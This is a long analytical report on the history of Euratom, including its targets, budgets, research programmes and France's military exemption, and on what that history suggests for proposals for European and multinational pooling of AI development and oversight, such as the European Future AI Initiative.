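# Why Euratom fell short of its founders' hopes, and what that predicts for pooled AI development

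## What Euratom was meant to do and what it achieved

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ("the Six") founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957 to build a civil nuclear industry together. On the same day they signed the treaty for the European Economic Community, the common market that grew into the European Union. Most of the hope was for Euratom. Guzzetti (1995) writes in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, published by the European Commission, that the common market looked at the time like the more awkward and less important project. Within ten years Euratom had shrunk to a research agency whose members could no longer agree on a programme. It still exists, and its purpose and tasks remain almost word for word in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Euratom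 is one of the few cases in which governments tried to pool a young, expensive technology with military uses, so its history bears on whether states could develop or oversee the most capable AI systems together.

The gap between hope and result is plainest in electricity. In May 1957 three experts whom the Six had appointed proposed 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity (what the stations can deliver at full output) by the end of 1967. In 1968 the Six had 17 nuclear stations with 2,277 megawatts between them, according to Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), a magazine summary of a European Commission White Paper. That is just under 2.3 million kilowatts, or 15 per cent of the proposal. (Guzzetti rounds it down to 2.2 million.)

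A nuclear power station makes electricity with steam and a turbine, as a coal station does, but its heat comes from splitting nuclei of uranium-235. Neutrons split the nuclei, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The French and British gas-graphite reactors of the 1950s could run on it, using graphite to slow the neutrons down and gas to carry off the heat. The American light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both jobs. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to work, so these reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised to a few per cent. An enrichment plant that continues to about 90 per cent makes material for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, absorbs neutrons. A chemical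 plant can then separate it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Plutonium can fuel reactors and can also be used in nuclear explosives (European Commission, 1977). Any pool of civil fuel plants therefore involved technology that could also be used to make weapons.

### From Messina to the treaty

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a common army, and a plan for political union fell with it. The European Coal and Steel Community survived, with the coal and steel industries of its six member countries under one authority. Jean Monnet, the French official who had inspired it, now led a pressure group, the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, which wanted to keep integrating one branch of the economy after another so that shared interests would draw the governments together. Atomic energy seemed ideal because the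 industry barely existed and the negotiators expected few vested interests. According to Guzzetti, they saw the sector as "virgin territory", a belief that soon proved false.

The foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in 1955 and set up a committee under the Belgian minister Paul-Henri Spaak. In its April 1956 report, the committee announced a technological revolution. Hopes went well beyond power stations, and people expected atomic energy to do roughly what steam had done in the nineteenth century. The committee therefore wanted the Six to own the sensitive parts of the fuel cycle in common, with one plant to enrich uranium and another to reprocess spent fuel.

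Governments supported Euratom for different reasons. According to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, an overview from a research archive on European integration, France wanted some control over German nuclear development and partners to share the cost of an enrichment plant. West Germany had renounced atomic weapons and cared more about a general common market. The economist Pierre Uri, whom Guzzetti quotes, described the result as a trade in which Germany agreed to Euratom on condition that it got the common market, while Euratom made the common market easier for French politicians to accept. Italy and the three smaller states thought they were too small to manage nuclear research alone. The United States, which strongly backed the project, hoped for a stronger Western Europe, research that stayed peaceful, and customers.

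American support had an early drawback. The United States offered Europe all the enriched uranium it might need at a low price, and the Six dropped their planned common enrichment plant before Euratom opened. Louis Armand, a Frenchman who later became Euratom's president, argued for taking the offer. He had a case on cost, because enriched uranium from a European plant would probably have cost two to three times as much. But the decision also removed the largest industrial facility that the Six would have had to run together.

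Meanwhile the Suez crisis of late 1956 had interrupted Europe's oil supply. On 16 November the ministers asked Armand, the German Franz Etzel and the Italian Francesco Giordani how much atomic energy the Six could produce in the near future, and how. These "three wise men" toured the United States, Britain and Canada. They reported in May 1957, about six weeks after the Six signed the treaty, in *A Target for Euratom* (in French, *Un objectif pour Euratom*; Armand, Etzel and Giordani 1957).

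Armand and colleagues chose the figure of 15 million kilowatts to limit energy imports. The Six already bought nearly a quarter of their energy abroad, most of it as Middle Eastern oil, and expected to buy a third by 1967, raising the annual cost from $2 billion to $4 billion. Nuclear heat was useful mainly in big power stations, so they estimated how much generating capacity would otherwise burn imported coal or oil. They expected this capacity to grow by 22.5 million kilowatts between the end of 1960 and the end of 1967, with another 5 million or so needed for replacements. They judged that nuclear plants could provide 15 million kilowatts of this total, which would hold fuel imports at about the 1963 level.

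The estimate of how much nuclear capacity European industry could build was based on a British forecast. By 1965, British firms were expected to be able to install 5 to 6 million kilowatts at home and export as much again. The engineering industries of the Six were about 1.6 times as large, so the same effort would yield more than 15 million kilowatts. This estimate is weaker than it looks, because the British nuclear industry had itself barely started.

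Armand and colleagues were almost candid about cost. They expected nuclear electricity to cost 11 to 14 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent), compared with 11 to 12 mills from new stations burning imported fuel. The nuclear stations would need about two and a half times as much capital, nearly $4 billion more in total. An electricity company had little reason to take that risk to improve the balance of payments, and Armand and colleagues warned that the target would be "totally illusory" unless the governments and the new Commission overcame this problem. They proposed tax allowances, a common law on accident liability and further study.

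### Tasks and powers

The treaty included none of this arithmetic. Article 1 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)* (1957) sets a more general aim, "creating the conditions necessary for the speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries", and Article 2 lists the tasks. The French leader-writer Francis Gérard reviewed many of these tasks at the height of the crisis in *The European nuclear research crisis* (1969). The last column below is based on his account and Guzzetti's.

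| Task | What Euratom could do | Position around 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and the spread of its results | Run its own programme and laboratories, and pay for work elsewhere | Good work in fusion and biology; no Euratom reactor on the market |
| Health standards | Set basic radiation limits for states to put into national law | Regulations in place |
| Investment | Collect the plans of firms and governments; put money into selected plants | Contracts with seven power stations, each below 300 megawatts |
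| Fuel supply, and ownership of special fissile materials (enriched uranium and plutonium) | Buy and allocate fuel through a Supply Agency with exclusive rights | Governments never accepted the agency's monopoly |
| Inspection | Check that nobody diverted nuclear material from its declared use | Working, and trusted by the United States for the uranium it supplied |
| Common market in nuclear goods | Abolish tariffs and quotas; let specialists work anywhere in the Six | Tariffs and quotas gone; buyers still preferred national suppliers |
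| Foreign agreements | Sign agreements with other countries | Agreements with the United States, Britain, Canada and others, alongside the members' own |

The Euratom Commission, a five-member executive independent of the governments, proposed programmes and ran them. The Council of national ministers made the decisions. It could decide some matters by majority, but under Article 7 every research programme needed a unanimous vote and could last no more than five years. An Assembly of national parliamentarians gave opinions and could censure the Commission, and a Court of Justice settled disputes about the treaty.

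The Commission had little control over what states did outside the pool. Under Article 5 it could ask governments and firms for their research plans and comment on them to discourage duplication. Similarly, firms had to report their investment plans, and the Commission hoped that information would guide their decisions. The treaty also left members free to pursue nuclear weapons on their own.

Guzzetti compares this with the Atomic Energy Authority that Britain set up in 1954. The Authority and the nationalised electricity board were the customers for Britain's nuclear stations, and the Authority also built enrichment and reprocessing plants. Euratom could not order such stations or plants. Armand said in 1958 that it would take no direct part in building or financing power stations and would be "only an intermediary". Euratom's design therefore gave it no means of meeting the best-known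 target set for it, even before any government began to obstruct it.

### From the first programme to the last

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1955 | Messina conference; the Spaak committee begins work |
| April 1956 | Spaak's committee proposes a common market and an atomic community |
| 25 March 1957 | The Six sign the Euratom treaty in Rome |
| May 1957 | The three wise men propose 15 million kilowatts by the end of 1967 |
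| 1 January 1958 | The treaty enters into force; first five-year research programme |
| November 1958 | Agreement with the United States on joint power stations |
| 1963 | Second five-year programme |
| May 1965 | Ministers quarrel over the budget and the purpose of Euratom |
| 1967 | The executives of the three Communities merge; the second programme ends without a successor |
| October 1968 | The merged Commission reports on Euratom's first ten years |
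| December 1968 | Ministers agree a stop-gap budget for 1969 |
| February 1973 | The Council adopts a new multiannual programme, for 1973 to 1976 |

The first research programme had a budget of 215 million units of account, each then worth one US dollar. That was less than a quarter of what the member states were spending on the same fields themselves. Euratom also spent the money slowly, with most of the spending coming after the middle of 1960 and some of the funds carried over into the second programme's budget.

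The treaty called for a Joint Research Centre. To save time, Euratom dropped the idea of building one from scratch and adopted sites that its members already had or were planning. The largest was Ispra in Italy, a general laboratory with its own reactor. Petten in the Netherlands had a reactor for testing materials, Geel in Belgium specialised in nuclear measurement, and Karlsruhe in Germany specialised in plutonium. A similar transfer from Grenoble fell through, so France hosted no part of the centre. Euratom struggled to find scientists because it was competing for them with the governments that funded it. In 1961 the centre had 1,466 scientific and technical staff, more than half of them at Ispra.

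Euratom spent more than half of its money in the ten years outside the centre, on contracts. There were some 850 research contracts, many of them small, and about 70 "contracts of association", in which Euratom paid on average 40 per cent of the costs of someone else's project and sent its own staff to take part. These associations suited research into nuclear fusion, the attempt to get energy by joining light nuclei. By the early 1960s Euratom had contracts with the main fusion laboratories in France, Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands, plus a group that kept them in touch with one another. According to Guzzetti, fusion was the only field in which Euratom coordinated all the main centres from the start. Historians usually credit Euratom only with fusion and radiation biology. He finds this ungenerous because its work in chemistry and metallurgy was also sound, though it served reactors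 that nobody went on to build.

The main project was Orgel, a power reactor that Ispra developed in the second programme, whose budget of 425 million units of account was twice that of the first. It used natural uranium as fuel, heavy water to slow the neutrons and an organic liquid to cool the core. The Commission picked this type because no member state was working on it. That was reasonable, since a pool that avoids work its members are doing does not compete with them and can concentrate its money. But it also meant that no member had a stake in the result. Manufacturers had made their basic investment decisions years before Euratom presented Orgel to them in October 1965, and light-water reactors were already on sale by then. In 1967 the Commission invited tenders for the design of a prototype, and the only bidder was the consortium that had built Orgel's experimental reactor. The Council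 abandoned the project in June 1969.

The quarrel of 1965 froze the second programme's budget at 430.5 million. After the 1967 merger, a single Commission was responsible for coal and steel, the common market and atomic energy, and Gérard describes its few nuclear experts as drowning among commissioners with more general knowledge. Ministers could not agree on a third five-year plan, so Euratom ran on interim budgets. They split the 1969 money equally between a joint programme for all six members and a supplementary one without France, and did not adopt another multiannual programme until February 1973. According to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a business-history paper, Euratom then concentrated on research such as fusion and gave up its ambition to develop its own commercial reactor.

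### How large the failure was

The target of 15 million kilowatts is a poor measure of Euratom's success. Guzzetti calls it "entirely unrealistic", and Armand, who helped set it, already said in Forum Memo's *Q & A* (1958), an interview from June, that the Six would probably not reach it. Governments had not yet taken up the proposal, some were short of money, French hopes of Saharan oil had grown stronger, and the stations were costing more than planned. He still expected a delay of only a few years.

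In 1968 the United States had 15 nuclear stations with 2,299 megawatts (about 2.3 million kilowatts), practically the same as the Six, even though it had the most complete nuclear industry in the world and did not have to negotiate among six governments. It is therefore hard to believe that any design of Euratom would have got Europe to 15 million kilowatts. Armand and colleagues had also calculated that the six countries separately meant to build about 6 million kilowatts by 1967, and the Six reached less than two-fifths of that. Whatever held nuclear power back in those years, including cheap oil, also held it back outside the pool. Euratom can still fairly be criticised because it was supposed to help its members build more than they had planned separately, and there is no sign in the totals that it did.

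The treaty's own aims are a fairer test, and the merged Commission applied it in a report to the Council on 9 October 1968. It admitted that "very few" of them had been achieved. Euratom's work had often been fruitful within its limits, the Commission wrote, but the Community had failed to coordinate its members' efforts, let alone combine them. Governments had kept their money for their own industries. Public bodies and electricity companies had ordered from national firms, so the end of tariffs and quotas had done little for nuclear manufacturers. In another passage, quoted by Gérard, the Commission also blamed the lack of a common energy policy.

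The Commission had a stake in this judgment because it was asking ministers for more coordination, which it would itself have carried out. It also put nearly all the blame on the member states. Its figures are harder to dismiss. The Six were spending about $800 million of public money a year on civil nuclear research, almost as much as the United States and more in proportion to national income. Less than 12 per cent of their nuclear research spending went through Euratom. Over ten years, Euratom's two programmes had cost about as much as the national programmes did in 1967 alone.

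The Six and the United States had similar spending and similar numbers of stations running, but the United States had far more on order. Communauté européenne gives about 20 stations under construction or on order in the Six, with some 6,000 megawatts of capacity, against more than a hundred in the United States, with around 60,000. Fuel prices do not obviously explain this tenfold difference in capacity. Electricity cost about a third less in America, so nuclear power should have found it easier to compete in Europe. The Commission blamed scattered national programmes and closed national markets. That is plausible, but American manufacturers also had a head start, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. They had been selling light-water reactors for several years by the time Euratom was looking for someone to build Orgel.

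## Plans for states to develop or oversee AI together

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways for states to pool work on AI. In joint development, states would pay for a shared laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. In joint research, they would study longer-term questions and leave companies to turn the results into products. In shared oversight, they would test AI systems, inspect developers or agree on rules, regardless of who builds the systems. Euratom tried the nuclear equivalent of all three. Its power reactor never reached the market and its members dropped the common enrichment plant, but its fusion research and inspections lasted. If AI followed the same pattern, a joint frontier laboratory would be the plan most likely to fail and joint inspection the most likely to last. That inference depends on how closely what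 could go wrong with AI models resembles what went wrong with reactors.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven states launched the newest of these plans at a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, the founders of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission. The seven states include every founder of Euratom except Belgium. The founders of EFAI want an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. They also hope it will keep AI researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

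They put the starting sum at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years. The states plan to add time on public supercomputers, amounting to 100 million hours a year for five years on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That is equal to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. This is a lot for academic research, but Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter alone has 24,000, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

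Most of the money therefore comes from companies, whereas governments paid for Euratom's programmes. This may spare the seven some of Euratom's quarrels over national payments. It also means that companies with something to sell are involved from the start, while Euratom presented its reactor to manufacturers only after years of work.

EFAI's legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which three or more EU countries can set up with the Commission's approval, and the Commission has promised to speed that approval up. An EDIC needs no new treaty, and a state that dislikes the project can stay out, an option the Six did not have once they had joined Euratom. EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's IDEAS research institute,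 sits on the advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

It is less clear what the laboratory will build. Telecompaper describes a lab for frontier models, but the founders titled their research aims "Beyond Large Language Models", which suggests a focus other than the systems that dominate the market. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* covers what looks like the same project under an earlier name. That project's early priorities were reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents that carry out long tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models" that predict how an environment will change. The leading companies already work intensively on reinforcement learning and agents, so EFAI would be competing with them in those areas.

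In *Frontier AI Initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expects EFAI's non-profit form to shield researchers from pressure to release products quickly, so that they can try methods that profit-seeking laboratories neglect. EFAI would then hand over the companies it had nurtured once private investors could fund them. Euratom's Commission reasoned in a similar way when it chose the Orgel reactor, which manufacturers then did not want. The handover is meant to prevent that outcome, but it will work only if investors want to back the companies. With its present funding and aims, EFAI is a joint research project with some hopes of joint development.

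### Proposals for a joint frontier laboratory

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, want something much bigger. They write for "bridge powers", their term for countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They think bridge powers that don't work together will have to choose between depending on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could restrict access or misuse data, and using less AI, which would leave them poorer and weaker. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) share this worry and expect the wealth and leverage from powerful AI to concentrate outside Europe by default.

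The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country or twenty will use it. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Euratom's nearest equivalent to training was the common enrichment plant that the Six dropped. Every country needed its own power stations anyway. On this point, the case for pooling is stronger for AI models than it was for most of the nuclear industry.

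Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs for the largest projects in the world, in billions of US dollars:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

These figures are extrapolated from past growth of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters, a method that Abecassis and colleagues warn is unreliable. Other estimates they cite vary widely. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, puts the cost of a leading run in 2028 at $1 billion to $10 billion. The figures also leave out staff, failed experiments and the repeated runs a laboratory needs to stay competitive. Even so, a partnership would need tens of billions for its infrastructure, and EFAI's first billion would cover only a small part of that.

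Abecassis and colleagues think a pool of bridge powers can succeed without matching American spending, because clever methods lower the cost. They point to the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. But this weakens their other argument, that states should pool because the cost is too large for any one of them. If the methods lower the cost far enough, a single company can pay it, as Mistral and DeepSeek did. A pool is worthwhile only while the cost is too high for one country but within reach of about ten.

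They also compare the partnership with three alternatives: importing closed models, using open models (anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model) and backing national companies. They rate the partnership well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, and conclude that it is the only viable path. But they assume that the partnership would work while judging the alternatives on their actual performance, a method that would have made Euratom look just as good in 1957.

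Open models are the most difficult competition for the plan proposed by Abecassis and colleagues. They estimate in one place that open models lag closed ones by more than six months, and in another that the lag is three months for certain capabilities. They accept that models with either lag would be good enough for many uses. They reply that licences can limit military use, and that security agencies in the United States and China will probably press developers to stop releasing the strongest models. The forecast is reasonable, and the case for spending tens of billions on a shared laboratory depends heavily on it.

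The estimate of available talent is generous too. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left those countries decades ago and have well-paid jobs in California. Euratom struggled to hire.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core sites, fewer than there are members, so that enough researchers work in the same place. Some states would therefore have no site, as France had none under Euratom. Members would contribute money, computing, data or people, and their rights to use the models could depend on what they put in. Appointed managers would run the laboratory under the states' supervision, without the long search for consensus that slowed earlier projects. Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founders. This is a large gap, since Euratom's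 trouble came partly from requiring a unanimous vote on every programme. They draw on CERN, Airbus, the ITER fusion project, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents, but not on Euratom.

The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory for the EU as a whole, costing €35 billion over three years, mainly to secure enough computing. The laboratory would make trustworthy AI its core scientific problem and pursue several approaches to it at once. All the researchers would work at one site, with between one and five separate computing centres. Companies could build on the public research and help to pay for it after screening, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join as partners. The laboratory would share its research openly where that was responsible and keep it secret where necessary.

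A follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create to run research with governments and industry. The 1957 Euratom treaty used the same name for important nuclear plants that the Community wanted to support. The EU, member states and companies would supply the core money, and the laboratory would earn more by licensing its technology and renting out computing time. The Council can create a Joint Undertaking by qualified majority, so a single government could not block it, whereas any government could block a Euratom programme. However, the EU's long-term budget still needs every government's agreement, and €35 billion would be hard to find outside it.

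### A company instead of a laboratory

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airbus for AI* that public research consortia are the wrong model because they have little access to risk capital, employ few people who know how to sell a product, and tend to split a fixed sum among some twenty research agendas. The result, they argue, is a set of publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. National companies do not solve the problem either. ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had under 4 per cent in France, its home market. Euratom had the opposite problem with domestic buyers, because the electricity companies of its six founding members were loyal to national suppliers.

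Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company owned by middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each country would put forward a national laboratory or company. Together they would train the expensive base model, share computing and sell one product under one brand. Each member would adapt the model to its own language and run it in its own data centres. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories, or even two. They estimate that a team of ten could build a first product from existing open models in three months, using about $150,000 of computing.

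Tan and colleagues warn that governments will want to favour their own firms, and cite the Swedish battery maker Northvolt and the European cloud project Gaia-X as projects that political interference spoiled. They propose banning permanent national quotas and agreeing in advance how to close the company if it fails. Euratom had no such closure plan, and ministers kept it going on interim budgets for years. But a company made up of one chosen organisation per country has national claims built into it, even without quotas. Tan and colleagues also say that the project can start without high-level approval and that every member organisation should have top-level political backing. Both may be true at different stages, but the hard negotiations would come between those stages.

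They warn of foreign firms buying up what public money has built, and give the example of AMD's purchase of Silo AI, a Finnish company that had relied on publicly funded supercomputers. AMD has since become a founding partner of EFAI, and Finland is a founding state.

Unlike the other plans, Belfield's includes the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), he proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in one very large project with private companies. This would immediately solve the problem of scale, because the leading firms and most of the computing power are American. The allies would still depend on American goodwill, and whether joining improved their position would depend on the rights they had secured beforehand.

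### Where the money would come from, and what "CERN" means

EFAI would have far fewer resources than these plans call for. Tan and colleagues price 100,000 GPU-hours at about $150,000. At that rate, the states' contribution would be worth about $150 million a year. With the private pledge of €160 million a year, the laboratory would have around €300 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations wants nearly €12 billion a year, more than thirty times as much.

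The EU has announced larger sums, but they are mostly targets for money that others should spend. Its InvestAI initiative aims to "mobilize" €200 billion through public-private partnerships, and much of that must come from companies, according to *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* in Communications of the ACM. One industry group has pledged €150 billion. EU officials declined repeated requests to discuss how they were lining up contributors.

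The initiative includes a plan for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven of them, backed by 18 member states, and released €5 billion to attract more than €30 billion in total (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*). Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which looks optimistic given how late the call opened.

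The gigafactories have also confused the debate about a "CERN for AI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, likened them to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when she announced them in February 2025. The comparison is poor because CERN's members run shared machines for a shared scientific programme, while a gigafactory supplies computing to firms and researchers who each pursue their own aims. The Centre for Future Generations uses the same label for a single laboratory with its own staff and mission. Readers could easily conclude that Europe has begun to develop AI jointly, when it has begun to share infrastructure. Euratom is not much help in predicting how the gigafactories will fare, because they require governments to agree on sites and subsidies and leave the research programme to others.

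### Plans for shared oversight

In the most radical proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested making one international body the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced development, share the benefits fairly and leave narrower AI systems unrestricted. They did not try to show that governments would agree to this. The proposal is mainly of historical interest in late 2026, when several companies in two rival countries sell frontier models, but it shows that giving a pool a real monopoly would require a worldwide ban on its competitors. Euratom had a legal monopoly over the supply of nuclear fuel, but its members never accepted it.

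Belfield's oversight scheme would leave AI development with existing developers. Governments would regulate their own frontier developers, with stricter duties for models that use more computing power. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, would check that national rules met a common standard. A separate agreement would keep advanced chips from countries whose regulation had not been certified, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty links access to civil nuclear technology with a promise not to build weapons.

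The chips give states a reason to join the scheme. American uranium created a similar incentive for Euratom, because the United States supplied it on condition that inspectors could track it. Such an incentive lasts only as long as states cannot get the same goods elsewhere, which for advanced chips depends on Chinese manufacturing. Government AI safety institutes in several countries already cooperate in a much lighter way and have run joint tests of models.

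### How AI in 2026 differs from reactors in 1957

In *The nuclear analogy in AI governance research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, who also worked on the Blueprint, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early development of the technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful, for example as warnings about arrangements that did not work, though critics often dismiss them because the technologies are so different. This report uses Euratom as such a warning, but some differences between AI and reactors are large enough to change what a warning means for AI.

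Governments did most nuclear research in the 1950s, often as a by-product of weapons programmes, so a state could keep its technology at home by instructing its own agency. Private companies lead in AI, and American firms alone planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Few European governments have a comparable programme to protect, which removes one obstacle that Euratom met, but a joint laboratory would have to compete with those firms for staff and customers. National development also remains an option. Gressani (2026), in *Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA*, presents a plan called Prométhée, by whose calculations France could still finance a frontier laboratory of its own.

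AI also moves much faster. If the cost of a leading training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a sum that pays for one such run in the first year of a five-year programme like Euratom's will pay for about 3 per cent of one in the fifth. Growth may well slow, but a pool that fixes its budget for five years, as EFAI's private partners have fixed their pledge, relies on that happening or on its researchers being able to do without the largest runs.

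Governments should also find it easier to share a trained model than Euratom's members found it to share reactors. Every member can run its own copy of the weights at no extra training cost, whereas a reactor can't be copied and its jobs and electricity go to the host. Members could still fight over who gets the laboratory and the data centres. Secrecy is harder, because a single careless or disloyal member could leak the model. If the pool publishes its results, as EFAI's commitment to open science implies, outsiders get them free and members may wonder why they are paying. Inspectors detect stolen plutonium mainly by checking whether any is missing, which doesn't work for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Belfield's scheme therefore starts from chips, which are physical objects that can be counted.

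The largest difference between Euratom and a pooled AI project is money. The Six together spent nearly as much as the United States on civil nuclear research, but they spent it separately. In AI, even the combined total is far smaller than the American one. Abecassis and colleagues count American computing clusters equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, against 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. Even a pool with no vetoes, national favouritism or waste would start with about a fourteenth of the American capacity, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to Euratom's. Shared oversight would not have this problem, because inspectors do not need to outspend the companies they inspect. They do need those companies' governments to let them in, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which have not joined EFAI or anything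 like it.

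## The military exemption

France accepted Euratom's inspectors on condition that they stay out of its weapons work. The negotiators argued about that condition for most of 1956, and their compromise affected the treaty's rules on secrecy, ownership and inspection. It left France with a sector closed to the other five members, and a later dispute over access to French sites was one reason a Euratom president lost his post.

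### From a civil community to a divided one

Monnet wanted Euratom to be purely civil. *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999) traces his reasoning to early 1955. Monnet thought that American nuclear weapons protected Western Europe well enough, and that France and West Germany should join on equal terms. The European Defence Community had also just failed, partly because influential people in France thought its treaty would rule out a French bomb.

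In October 1954, more than half a year before the Messina conference, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He made the promise as part of the Paris Accords, which allowed West Germany to rearm. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and the treaty behind it was due to expire in 1998. Adenauer had also invoked the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its commitments.

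At the end of 1954 the French government authorised secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a submarine. In March 1955 its National Defence Committee approved some military nuclear work, ruled out a European nuclear force and told the foreign minister to seek a European organisation for atomic energy. The committee had concluded that France could not carry out a complete civil and military programme alone.

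The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state agency in charge of France's nuclear programme, at first feared that Euratom would force it to share its discoveries. Deschamps explains in *Euratom and France's military plans* that its managers came to support Euratom because, if the Six shared the cost of France's civil programme, France could spend more of its own money on weapons. The other five members would then be helping to pay for work they could not inspect, and the same could happen in any pool that exempts defence.

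Armand's subcommittee avoided the military question in its first draft of the atomic plan in 1955. Monnet's Action Committee raised it on 18 January 1956 by demanding a Community with exclusively peaceful purposes. The committee's members included the leaders of the French and German socialist parties, and the French leader, Guy Mollet, became prime minister about two weeks later. On 5 February his government set up a committee for research on the military uses of atomic energy, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* (2026). The next day René Mayer, the French head of the coal and steel authority, and the French ambassador told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that France would never permanently renounce nuclear weapons while others had them. Dulles suggested a pause of perhaps five years.

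Spaak turned this idea into a formal compromise. No member would test a bomb for five years, and Euratom would then vote on whether its members could recover the right to make weapons. Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, which must be a slip for 1956. Spaak's committee did not exist before the Messina conference of June 1955, and Skogmar places the proposal after the committee's report of April 1956. American officials liked the proposal, partly because it would delay West Germany's demand for an end to its own ban. They kept quiet in public after their ambassador in Paris warned that any renunciation would fail if the French saw it as an American project.

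The French government accepted the moratorium as a basis for talks and then interpreted it very narrowly. It told parliament that France was only promising not to test a bomb for four or five years, and that no bomb would be ready before then anyway. In July 1956 parliament voted for Euratom by 332 to 181.

The German negotiators wanted Euratom to inspect military plants as well as civil ones. They feared the French would use Euratom to study German technology while withholding their own by classing it as military. Some of the German opposition had a motive other than equality. Franz-Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, admitted in private that he wanted to keep a German bomb possible.

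Mollet and Adenauer settled the outline in Paris on 6 November 1956, according to the book chapter *The Relance Européenne and the Nuclear Dimension of Franco-German Rapprochement*. The Suez crisis was at its height, which Deschamps says convinced France that it needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible. Adenauer accepted that France could do the research for a test explosion within four years, and he softened his demand for inspection of everything. In return, Mollet accepted exceptions to Euratom's monopoly on fuel supply and promised to work towards completing the Euratom and common market treaties together. Adenauer was determined to get the common market, and in January 1957 he made the last concession on inspection, accepting that it would not cover defence installations.

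The treaty omitted the moratorium, which would have restricted France more than its government had told parliament. According to a document posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD, France decided in July 1958 to hold its first test in early 1960, and exploded the device on 13 February 1960. A five-year ban would have run until May 1961 if counted from the foreign ministers' meeting in Venice in May 1956, or until 1963 if counted from when the treaty came into force.

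### Where shared control ends

The rules that came out of this bargain are still in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Articles 24 to 27 cover secrecy. Article 24 applies when Euratom's own research produces information that could harm a member state's defence interests if released. The Commission gives the information a provisional secrecy grade and sends it to the governments, which have three months to ask for a different one. The highest grade any government requests applies, and changing it later takes a unanimous vote in the Council. Any one government can therefore classify a joint result, and the others cannot release it without that government's vote.

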